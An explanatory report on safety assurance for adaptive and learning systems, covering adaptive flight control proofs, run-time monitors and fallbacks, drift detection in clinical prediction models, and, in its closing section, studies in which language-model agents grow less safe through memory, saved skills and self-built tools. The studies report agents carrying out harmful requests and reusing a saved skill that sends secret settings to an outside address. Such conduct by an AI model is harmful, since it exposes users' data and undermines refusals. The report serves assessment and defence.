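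An assessor can ask the developer for that comparison without settling the general dispute. If the fixed controller performs as well, the developer should use it and avoid having to certify adaptation. Jacklin called it good practice to prefer a non-adaptive controller whenever one is good enough. If the adaptive controller performs better, the safety case should state the controller's margins for the chosen filter, measured with the real delay and computer, instead of citing a general guarantee for L1 control.

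### Deep networks

The one-variable proof works because the adjustable number k multiplies a known signal. The same cancellation works for many parameters if the correction has the form θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …, where the functions φ are fixed and only the weights θ change. A deep network has this form if its last layer is linear and all the other layers are frozen. The frozen layers compute the functions φ, and the last layer applies the weights θ.

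The frozen layers must, however, be able to represent whatever has changed in the aircraft. If the best possible weights still leave an error of up to ε, the proof changes from V' = −mx² to

V' ≤ −mx² + ε|x|.

V is now guaranteed to fall only while |x| is larger than ε/m. With ε = 0.2 and m = 2, the guarantee disappears once the deviation is below 0.1. Inside that band the weights can drift, much as k did under noise, so the controller again needs a dead zone or limits. The developer also has to justify ε for damage that nobody has seen, which is harder than measuring it on test data.

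When the inner layers change too, the output no longer depends linearly on the weights and the terms do not cancel. Control theorists have derived update rules for all the layers of a deep network by approximating it near its current weights and adding a control term to compensate for the remaining error. The proofs for these rules require limits on the weights and the approximation error. They typically guarantee that the aircraft follows its commands, but not that the network has learned a correct model, so weights that hold the aircraft steady in one manoeuvre can be wrong for the next.

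All these proofs also need an error that the system can measure, because without one the developer cannot construct V. A flight controller can compute its error from the commanded and measured pitch rates. A camera network that detects people on a factory floor has no such signal. If it misses someone, it cannot detect the mistake from the image, and if it trains on its own outputs, it may come to miss that person more consistently.

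Certified parameter regions do not require such a signal in operation. A system could in principle keep its weights inside the kind of box that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify for batch updates. The certificate would then hold after every learning step, however bad the new data. But certified accuracy on the original task does not show that an aircraft is stable with a changing controller. The box also leaves little room for change before the last layers of a deep network, so the certificate covers roughly as much adaptation as the Lyapunov proof.

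### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, which makes it harder to find a quantity that always falls. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The learner may also have to try actions that currently look worse to find out whether they are better, and each change in its behaviour alters the situations from which it learns next. Wilkinson and colleagues expected planners based on reinforcement learning to work mainly away from live operation, where someone can check a plan before it is used. They asked for monitors and a fallback when such planners are used in real time.

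*SafeAdapt* certifies regions that keep a reinforcement learner to safe actions. These regions are useful while the developer's classification of actions remains correct, but damage may make it wrong. A steep turn that was safe with an intact wing may overload a cracked one, and a system that stays inside its certified region could still choose that turn. The guarantee is therefore more dependable when the system adapts to a new task under familiar conditions than when the conditions have changed.

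A developer who wants a deep network or reinforcement learner to adapt in flight can avoid proving anything about how it learns by limiting its influence. Suppose a fixed controller makes the deviation follow x' = −mx, and a learned correction c is added to the right-hand side. If the software never lets c exceed 0.2 in either direction and m is 2, the deviation always settles within 0.2/2 = 0.1 of zero, whatever the network has learned. The developer still has to check the delay and the actuators, as in the earlier examples. The limit also prevents the system from rescuing a badly damaged aircraft, because a correction of 0.2 cannot compensate for a fault that needs 2.

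## Run-time monitors and fallbacks

A developer can give adaptation more authority than such a limit allows by adding a run-time monitor that switches control to a fallback when something goes wrong.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Rushby sketched in his slides, goes back to Seto and colleagues in 1998, and Lui Sha described it for aerospace in 2001. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues note that Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

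F3269 is a standard from the standards body ASTM International. ASTM published it in 2017 and revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is meant for drones, though parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. ASTM calls the method run-time assurance and surrounds the unverified function with four kinds of component:

- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400°.
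- A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the function, or of the whole aircraft, with a threshold.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- One or more recovery functions serve as fallbacks.

The designer sets an outer limit, which the aircraft must never exceed, and an alarm threshold inside it. If the fallback brings the aircraft back below the threshold, the monitor may return control to the adaptive function. The fallback can also keep control indefinitely while the aircraft stays between the threshold and the limit. If the aircraft exceeds the limit, the protection has failed.

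A monitor that checks only the aircraft's behaviour does not need access to the adaptive function's source code. ASTM also intends the architecture to let manufacturers upgrade the function after certification with few changes to the approval.

### What the developer still has to verify beforehand

With run-time assurance, the developer verifies the monitor, the switch and the fallback before deployment instead of the adaptive function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components need the same assurance level that the function would have needed. The developer still benefits, because software that compares an angle with a threshold is much easier to verify than a learning controller.

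The developer also has to show where the protection works. It covers only the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose the monitor needs a radio altimeter that works only below 2,500 feet, and the fallback works only above 500 feet. The aircraft is protected only between 500 and 2,500 feet, and the developer must extend the coverage or prohibit operation outside that range. An assessor should ask for this analysis for each hazard separately, since a monitor for bank angle may work at every height but never detect a wrong altitude.

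Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends verifying the architecture with formal methods. The learning component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is supposed to keep this from affecting safety. It can do so only inside the covered region and only for hazards the monitor can detect.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for a verified fallback by checking the fallback's commands during operation. The fallback can, for example, propose a complete manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. The checker stores the manoeuvre only if it is safe, so a verified manoeuvre remains available if the next proposal fails. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture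 provably prevented collisions. The developer still has to verify the checker before deployment, including its model of how the aircraft moves.

### What to monitor

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend monitors for violated assumptions, lost convergence and excessive computing load. An adaptive flight controller might use these checks:

| What can go wrong | Example of a check | What the check can miss |
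|---|---|---|
| Inputs leave the operating domain | Is the airspeed within the range that the stability proof covers? | An unusual combination of individually normal inputs |
| Parameters leave their permitted region | Is the gain below its limit of 12? | A permitted gain that no longer suits the aircraft |
| Adaptation does not converge | Has the control error shrunk within two seconds? | Convergence on a poor solution |
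| The computer runs out of time | Does each control cycle finish in 80% of the time available? | A punctual but wrong answer |
| The aircraft misbehaves | Is the pitch within 5° of the command? | A fault that has not yet affected the motion |

Computing load matters most for networks that add neurons as they learn. If a control cycle lasts 20 ms and each neuron takes 0.01 ms, the network can have at most 2,000 neurons. An alarm at 80% of the cycle would stop the network's growth at 1,600 neurons, before any command arrives late.

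Checks on the inputs and the algorithm can give a warning while the aircraft is still flying normally. A check on the aircraft's motion also catches faults that nobody anticipated, but it leaves less time to respond. Neither kind of check is suited to finding slow change across a fleet, because that requires data from many aircraft.

### Whether a safe fallback exists

Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish adaptive functions by their role. If a function estimates a parameter only to improve efficiency, the system can usually return to a fixed value. For example, software might estimate an engine's efficiency to choose the most economical speed, with a permitted range of 0.90 to 1.10 times the nominal value. If the estimate reaches 1.13, the monitor rejects it and the software uses the midpoint, 1.00. The aircraft burns a little more fuel, and the developer only has to show that the jump from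 1.13 to 1.00 causes no unsafe change in thrust.

Resetting an estimate to the midpoint of its permitted range is riskier when a controller uses the estimate to calculate its gains. An error within the range can then reduce stability, and the jump to the midpoint can upset the aircraft.

Direct adaptive control after damage may have no safe fallback. In the earlier one-variable example, a damaged aircraft with a = 5 needs a gain above 5. Suppose the adaptive controller has stabilized the aircraft with a gain of 10, and a false alarm then triggers a switch to a fallback with a gain of 3, which suited the undamaged aircraft. The deviation now follows x' = (5 − 3)x and doubles every 0.35 seconds.

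Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone study, ALAADy, in which the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This fallback can be acceptable over unpopulated land, but it would be catastrophic with passengers on board.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to keep the aircraft within its limit. Suppose that once adaptation fails, the deviation from the commanded pitch grows at a rate of 1 per second, so that x' = x. After t seconds it is eᵗ times as large. The limit is 10°, detection and switching take 0.5 s, and the deviation rises by another 20% before the fallback reverses it. The alarm threshold A must therefore satisfy

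A × e^0.5 × 1.2 ≤ 10°, which gives A ≤ 5.05°.

With an alarm at 5°, the deviation reaches 8.2° by the time the fallback takes over and peaks at 9.9°. An alarm at 8° would be useless, because the deviation would exceed 13° before the fallback had any effect. The threshold is sensitive to each assumption:

| Assumption changed | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1° |
| The fallback overshoots by 50% | 4.0° |
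| Detection and switching take 1 s | 3.1° |
| The deviation grows twice as fast | 3.1° |
| A pilot takes over after 3 s | 0.4° |

If the sensor can read half a degree low, the developer must also subtract that half degree from the threshold. ASTM requires the designer to account for all the delays from sensor input to completed recovery, including the time to select and initialise the fallback. Tests of the fallback should start from the state in which it will take over, here 8.2° and increasing by 8.2° a second, because a fallback that works well in calm flight may not recover from that state.

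A pilot is a poor fallback for a fast failure because normal flight would constantly exceed the 0.4° in the last row. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that current safety assurance relies on handing control from automation to a human. The paper studies aircraft with fewer pilots, in which automation would have to take over more of the fallback role.

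A fixed threshold also has to allow for the worst conditions, so it can be stricter than necessary the rest of the time. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, 50 m at 4 m/s² on a wet road, and 100 m at 2 m/s² on snow. With one threshold for all three, it would have to brake 100 m before every obstacle. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) proposes limits that change with the conditions, according to rules that engineers have written and judged safe beforehand. This reduces unnecessary braking, but the monitor has to recognise the road surface. If it misclassifies a wet road as dry, the car will start braking 25 m too late.

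### Switching without a jolt

Switching to the fallback controller can jolt the aircraft, just as engaging the adaptive gains can. If the adaptive controller is commanding 8° of elevator and the fallback commands 2°, the reversion transient is a 6° change in the command within one control cycle.

To avoid this, the software can blend the two commands:

u = (1 − w) × u_adaptive + w × u_fallback,

where w rises from 0 to 1. At 50 cycles a second, blending over half a second changes the command by only 0.24° per cycle if both controllers hold steady. But the failing controller keeps part of its authority during the blend. If the developer cautiously assumes that the fallback achieves nothing until the blend is complete, the total delay rises from 0.5 s to 1 s and the alarm threshold falls from 5.1° to 3.1°. Blending is therefore suitable only when the deviation grows slowly enough.

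A blend is also no safer than the commands that go into it. If the adaptive function starts producing wild values, the software should fade from its last acceptable command instead of its current one.

The fallback must also be ready when it takes over. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a steady offset. If such a fallback runs in the background, a 1° error can persist because the aircraft isn't following the fallback's commands. With an integral gain of 0.1 per second, the fallback will have accumulated 6° of unwanted elevator after a minute. The developer can prevent this by continually resetting the accumulated sum so that the fallback's output matches the command in use.

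Returning control to the adaptive function also requires care, because the aircraft may otherwise switch back and forth between it and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. If the alarm is set at 5°, the monitor might wait until the deviation has stayed below 3° for ten seconds. The adaptive function should not resume with the parameters that caused the alarm. It also needs a rule for learning while the fallback is in control, since it may otherwise attribute the effects of the fallback's commands to its own commands.

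### False alarms

A lower threshold gives the fallback more time but causes more false alarms. Suppose that deviations in routine operation have a standard deviation of 1° and the monitor checks them ten times a second. If they are normally distributed and independent from one check to the next, a 5° threshold causes about one false alarm every 48 hours, while a 4° threshold causes more than two an hour.

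The monitor could wait for three high readings in a row, which would eliminate most alarms caused by brief noise. However, the two extra readings take 0.2 s, so the highest safe threshold drops from 5.1° to 4.1°. Waiting also does little to prevent alarms from a gust that lasts a second, because all three readings will be high.

False alarms can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. If each unnecessary reversion has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident, one false alarm every 48 hours adds about 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and setting the threshold to achieve it. It also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function. Such a function would trigger the fallback often even if every alarm were genuine.

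### Common-cause failure

Suppose that adaptation fails dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour, and that the monitor, switch and fallback together fail to prevent the consequences with probability 10⁻⁴. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose that 1% of the adaptation failures have a cause that also disables the protection. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

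about 100 times higher. Making the protection ten times more reliable against independent failures would barely change this result, while halving the common-cause share would almost halve the risk. To keep the combined rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷, the developer has to show that no more than about one adaptation failure in 10,000 has a common cause. Even the independent figure of 10⁻⁷ is 100 times higher than civil aviation's 10⁻⁹ target.

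A monitor and the adaptive function it checks can fail together if they share a sensor. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to follow the runway centre line. In a flight simulator, they found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway entirely. A monitor that took the aircraft's position from the same network would not detect the error, so it would need an independent source such as satellite navigation. The monitor and the adaptive function can also share a power supply, a computer or a mistaken assumption about how the aircraft flies, which separate hardware would not correct.

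The 10⁻⁴ figure also needs evidence. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating it by testing alone takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. The figure can also get worse in service, because a monitor that has failed silently looks the same as a working one that has detected no problem. If the protection fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and maintenance staff test it every 20 hours, it will be broken about 10⁻⁴ of the time on average. With a test every 1,000 hours, that rises to 5 × 10⁻³.

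### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises a human pilot. It prevents the pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a tight turn. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example of run-time assurance in which the pilot is the unverified function.

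According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot pulls the aircraft up. In ASTM's example, the pilot regains control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. Because the system acts only at the last instant, pilots can fly low on purpose without constant interventions. They can also override it.

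AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 10 people and 14 F-16s over the fleet's remaining life, DefenceTalk reported. The type of accident it is designed to prevent accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). AFRL, which helped to develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of those deaths.

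The rescues are strong evidence that a monitor and a fallback can work together in real emergencies, but much weaker evidence about how often the system fails. Even if it had never missed an emergency, 11 successes would show only that it fails less than about 24% of the time, at 95% confidence, a bound far above 10⁻⁴. Air Force Reserve Command also reports that testers check fixes for problems found in the field. Each fix changes a component that the safety case relies on, so it needs the same care as any other update.

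### Trials with learning controllers

There is less evidence from learning systems. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has flown for two decades with a neural network that learns the difference between the design model and the real aircraft. A human safety pilot served as the fallback. They also present a design for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a verified recovery function as the first fallback and the pilot as the second.

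*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft near another. Run-time assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. The plan allowed only daytime flights in scenarios already tried in simulation, and the pilots would end the test if unforeseen conditions arose. As with the X-62A, success under these precautions would provide little evidence about unsupervised operation.

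More recent work applies the same basic structure to larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use language or vision models, with alarm thresholds calibrated from test results. The paper is a research agenda and does not report a trial.

### Hazards that no monitor can sense

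A monitor can respond only to something it can measure. Auto GCAS, for instance, cannot detect a new mast that nobody has added to its terrain map. A monitor that checks the confidence of a forklift's camera system may find nothing wrong when the system misses a worker.

A different sensor can sometimes detect a hazard that the existing ones miss. A laser scanner, for example, could stop the forklift for any object in its path without having to recognise people. But it would also stop for a loose sheet of plastic, and it might not detect a worker about to step out from behind a shelf. If no available sensor can detect a hazard, the developer has to either remove the hazard, such as by keeping people out of the aisle, or base the safety case on evidence about the adaptive function itself.

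### Would a complete monitor make adaptation unnecessary?

A sceptic can object that a monitor able to detect every unsafe action must already encode how to act safely. If so, the developer could leave out the adaptive function and build a controller from the monitor and the fallback.

Recognising danger is much easier than doing the whole job well. Auto GCAS can detect that an aircraft is about to hit a mountain and pull it up, but it cannot fly a mission. A fallback may keep an aircraft safe but use more fuel or give a rougher ride. The adaptive function is worth having if it performs better than the fallback during the many hours without an alarm.

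This reply does not work when adaptation is meant to save a damaged aircraft. A safe fallback would also have to control the damaged aircraft, and a developer who had one could use it from the start. Without one, a monitor can warn the crew or prevent the adaptive controller from engaging on an undamaged aircraft, but recovery still depends on the stability proof.

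## Detecting change in service

A system can become less safe even if its weights stay fixed, through changes too slow for a run-time monitor to catch. The world may change around the system, people may alter the data by acting on its outputs, or an AI agent may collect memories and tools that change how it behaves.

| What changes | How it shows | Evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Inputs look different, or errors rise although the inputs look the same | Test results from the old conditions |
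| The data, because people act on the outputs | Predicted events stop happening, or happen because of the prediction | Accuracy figures and training labels collected in service |
| An agent's memory, skills or tools | The same request gets a different response from the same weights | Safety tests run with an empty memory or an older set of tools |

None of these changes shows up in the weights' checksum.

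### When the world changes

Sometimes the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. In 2016, for example, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ damage. The patients and their blood tests had not changed, but, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out, models trained on the old definition were then predicting a condition that doctors no longer defined that way.

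A change can also spoil one use of a model and leave another intact. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients a hospital would admit, then run on records from 2018 to 2023. One measure of its performance was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was admitted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.860 on the training years and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

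Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model overestimates everyone's risk by five percentage points, the ranking stays the same, but at 150 arrivals a day the model predicts 7.5 too many daily admissions. An assessor must therefore identify which measure the safety claim depends on. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did not improve it further (0.892).

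### How long detection takes

Suppose a hospital checks 100 of a model's predictions each week against the correct diagnosis. The error rate was 5% at release, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383.

Collecting the necessary cases takes almost four weeks. If the manufacturer replaces the model every two weeks, the hospital has 200 cases for each version and only slightly better than an even chance of noticing the fault before that version is replaced. The hospital could pool cases from several versions, but then it could not tell which version was responsible for a rise in errors.

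Smaller changes take many more cases to detect. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 150 cases, but a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,120, or 31 weeks.

These figures are for a single test. A hospital that repeats the test every week with the same 5% risk of a false alarm will get two or three a year on average. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% for the whole year, it must lower the risk for each test to about 0.1%. The test then needs about 900 cases, which take nine weeks to collect.

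The delay is longer if labels arrive late or the fault affects only some patients. If the label is whether a patient survives for 30 days, it arrives a month late. If the fault affects only a group that makes up a tenth of cases, the hospital collects ten relevant labels a week and needs about 38 weeks to reach 383. The most direct remedy is to label more cases, since checking 400 a week would reveal the original fault in about one week. Otherwise the manufacturer has to release new versions less often or accept that nobody will measure a moderate decline in any of them.

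### Monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes

Monitoring inputs is faster because it needs no labels. If the average brightness of a camera's images shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the shift is obvious in a sample of 10,000 images, where it equals ten standard errors. A busy camera can collect that many in a day. But a test this sensitive also detects harmless changes, and it would not have detected the new definition of sepsis.

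The number of inputs that have drifted is also a poor guide to how much a model's performance has fallen. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes a research model for infections that resist all the usual antibiotics. Its AUROC fell from 0.924 in cross-validation on data from 2020 to 2023 to 0.586 on data from 2024. Only three of its inputs had drifted past the usual limit, but the share of resistant infections had fallen from 76% to 38%. An input monitor would have flagged the three variables without showing that the model was now little better than guessing. The 2024 data contained only 60 cases, so the true fall in AUROC could be considerably smaller or larger.

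An input alarm is most useful as a reason to label more cases quickly, so that their outcomes can be used to judge whether the system has become less safe. If the change in inputs is permanent, the developer should also revise the stated operating assumptions. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such assumptions under version control with the model and updating them as evidence from operation accumulates.

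### Epic's sepsis models

Outcome data can also show that a model never worked as well as its developer believed. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 at one large academic centre, where it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

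Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases:

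| Health system | AUROC | Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for its poor record, including its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's output may have reflected a judgement the doctor had already made.

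The new version is better, but the thresholds show why results from one hospital do not carry over to another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the criteria within the first hour, before they had a blood count, and Epic advises against using the score in that situation.

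The study compares sites and provides little information about decline over time, because data collection lasted between two and 18 months at each site. It does show that a worse version can stay in service after a better one is released. More than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025.

### When people act on a prediction

A model can look worse than it is when its alerts lead to successful treatment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without treatment. The model raises alerts for 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and half of its alerts are correct. Doctors then treat everyone with an alert and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The hospital's records now show 60 deteriorations, 40 of them after an alert. Measured sensitivity has dropped to 67%, and only 25% of alerts appear correct, although the model has not changed.

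*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured the effect in simulations of a model that never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value. The size of the error depends on how often doctors respond and how well the treatment works, so these percentages do not apply to every hospital.

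Retraining on the same records can turn this false decline into a real one. In the example, a new model would learn that patients who resemble those 160 have a 25% risk of deteriorating, although their risk without treatment is 50%. It would then warn less often, and some patients would go untreated. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that the developers of a Scottish model had to consider this problem when preparing version 4, because family doctors could already see and act on version 3's scores.

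Feedback can also hide harm. If a model wrongly predicts that a group of patients will die even with intensive treatment, and doctors withhold it for that reason, the patients die and the prediction looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can cause harm after deployment while its measured performance stays good, and that a decline in its ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients can be a sign of benefit. An outcome monitor that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a harmful model or raise a false alarm about a helpful one.

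Vehicles have a similar problem. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* notes that a driver who receives many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them or switch them off. This changes the data that the manufacturer then collects.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy on them. Once the alerts are part of normal care, however, this may put those patients at risk. Hospitals can also watch death rates or other outcomes directly, but these can change with the season or with new treatments. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. For the share of correct alerts it is

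true share = observed share − (effect of the model on the event rate) / (alert rate).

In the example, the model lowered the event rate from 10% to 6%, an effect of −0.04, and 16% of patients had an alert. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.04/0.16 = 0.50, which is correct. But a real hospital does not know that 10% of its patients would have deteriorated without the model. It has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records, and it must assume, without being able to test this, that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

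### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Recalls are the most visible sign that a medical device has failed in service. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recall events among 950 AI devices, concentrated in 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall.

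Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also searched American adverse-event reports and manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries. The most common type of problem among the recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and wrong outputs.

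Neither study can measure drift. Recalls soon after clearance point more to inadequate original evidence than to gradual decline. A slow decline may never lead to a recall, because each missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary error. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would not include a declining model that a manufacturer corrected with such an update.

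Incident reports cannot replace measurement. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report or notice in either of the two databases searched. Some matches may have been missed because the search relied on device and manufacturer names. Even so, a hospital that waits for published reports will probably miss many faults. Reports also omit the total number of uses, so ten reports could mean ten failures in a thousand uses or in a million.

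### Agents that learn from memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how the safety of language-model agents changes as they learn from past tasks. The agents could change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

In the memory experiment, an agent repaired ordinary software for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. For each type of change to the parts around the model, the researchers also tried a simple remedy, an extra instruction in the prompt:

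| What could change | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools taken from the Internet (Qwen3-235B) | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

In the memory experiment, instructing the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

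Another of their experiments suggests that the decline can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe responses had risen sharply. The researchers tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the result is mainly illustrative. Still, it suggests testing an agent after significant additions to its memory, since a monthly test could miss such a change for weeks.

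*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories make models less safe because of their content or because they lengthen the prompt. The study kept the weights of seven models fixed and filled their memories only with harmless tasks. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three sets of safety tests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. In a further run, GPT-4o reached 51% with memories but only 38% with extra instructions of the same length in their place, so the content was responsible for most of the effect.

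The memories recorded how to finish tasks but little about when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and the researchers saw no recovery over 800 steps. Part of the rise in unsafe behavior, however, reflects greater ability. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks in which Claude had become unsafe and attributed 39% of them mainly to memories that had helped it produce the right output format. In those tasks, Claude may have been no more cautious before, just less able to carry out the request.

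Storing examples of refusals reduced the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A developer who uses this remedy has to measure both effects.

### Saved skills and acquired tools

Some agents turn a successful task into a skill, a saved procedure they can reuse. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, cleared everything except the saved skills, and then gave them three new harmless tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up software that sends secret settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. When someone much later asks only for the standard setup, the agent sends the secrets again.

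All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session (14 according to a second AI judge). Average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones.

This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a decline after harmless tasks alone, because the two studies tested different things. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the agent complied with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues measured how often harmless requests led to harm. An assessor needs both kinds of test because harmless experience can make an agent more compliant without teaching it a harmful procedure.

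Mao and colleagues also compared protections on one agent, OpenClaw. Their own method, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries harder to preserve the useful steps. SecureClaw is an existing tool that applies fixed security rules:

| Protection | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
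| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differed in harm by a single task, while SecureClaw completed many more tasks. SecureClaw, the simpler rule-based tool, therefore looks like the better choice, at least for this agent. The size of the effect in current products is uncertain because all the combinations used the same language model and none of the agent studies here tested the most capable models of autumn 2026.

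New tools can introduce faults. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, using that tool unsafely could cause damage, for instance if the archive contained a malicious file path. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Success on the first task does not indicate whether an agent has this weakness. The researchers suggest scanning each new tool for known faults and checking it again before each reuse, but they did not test this.

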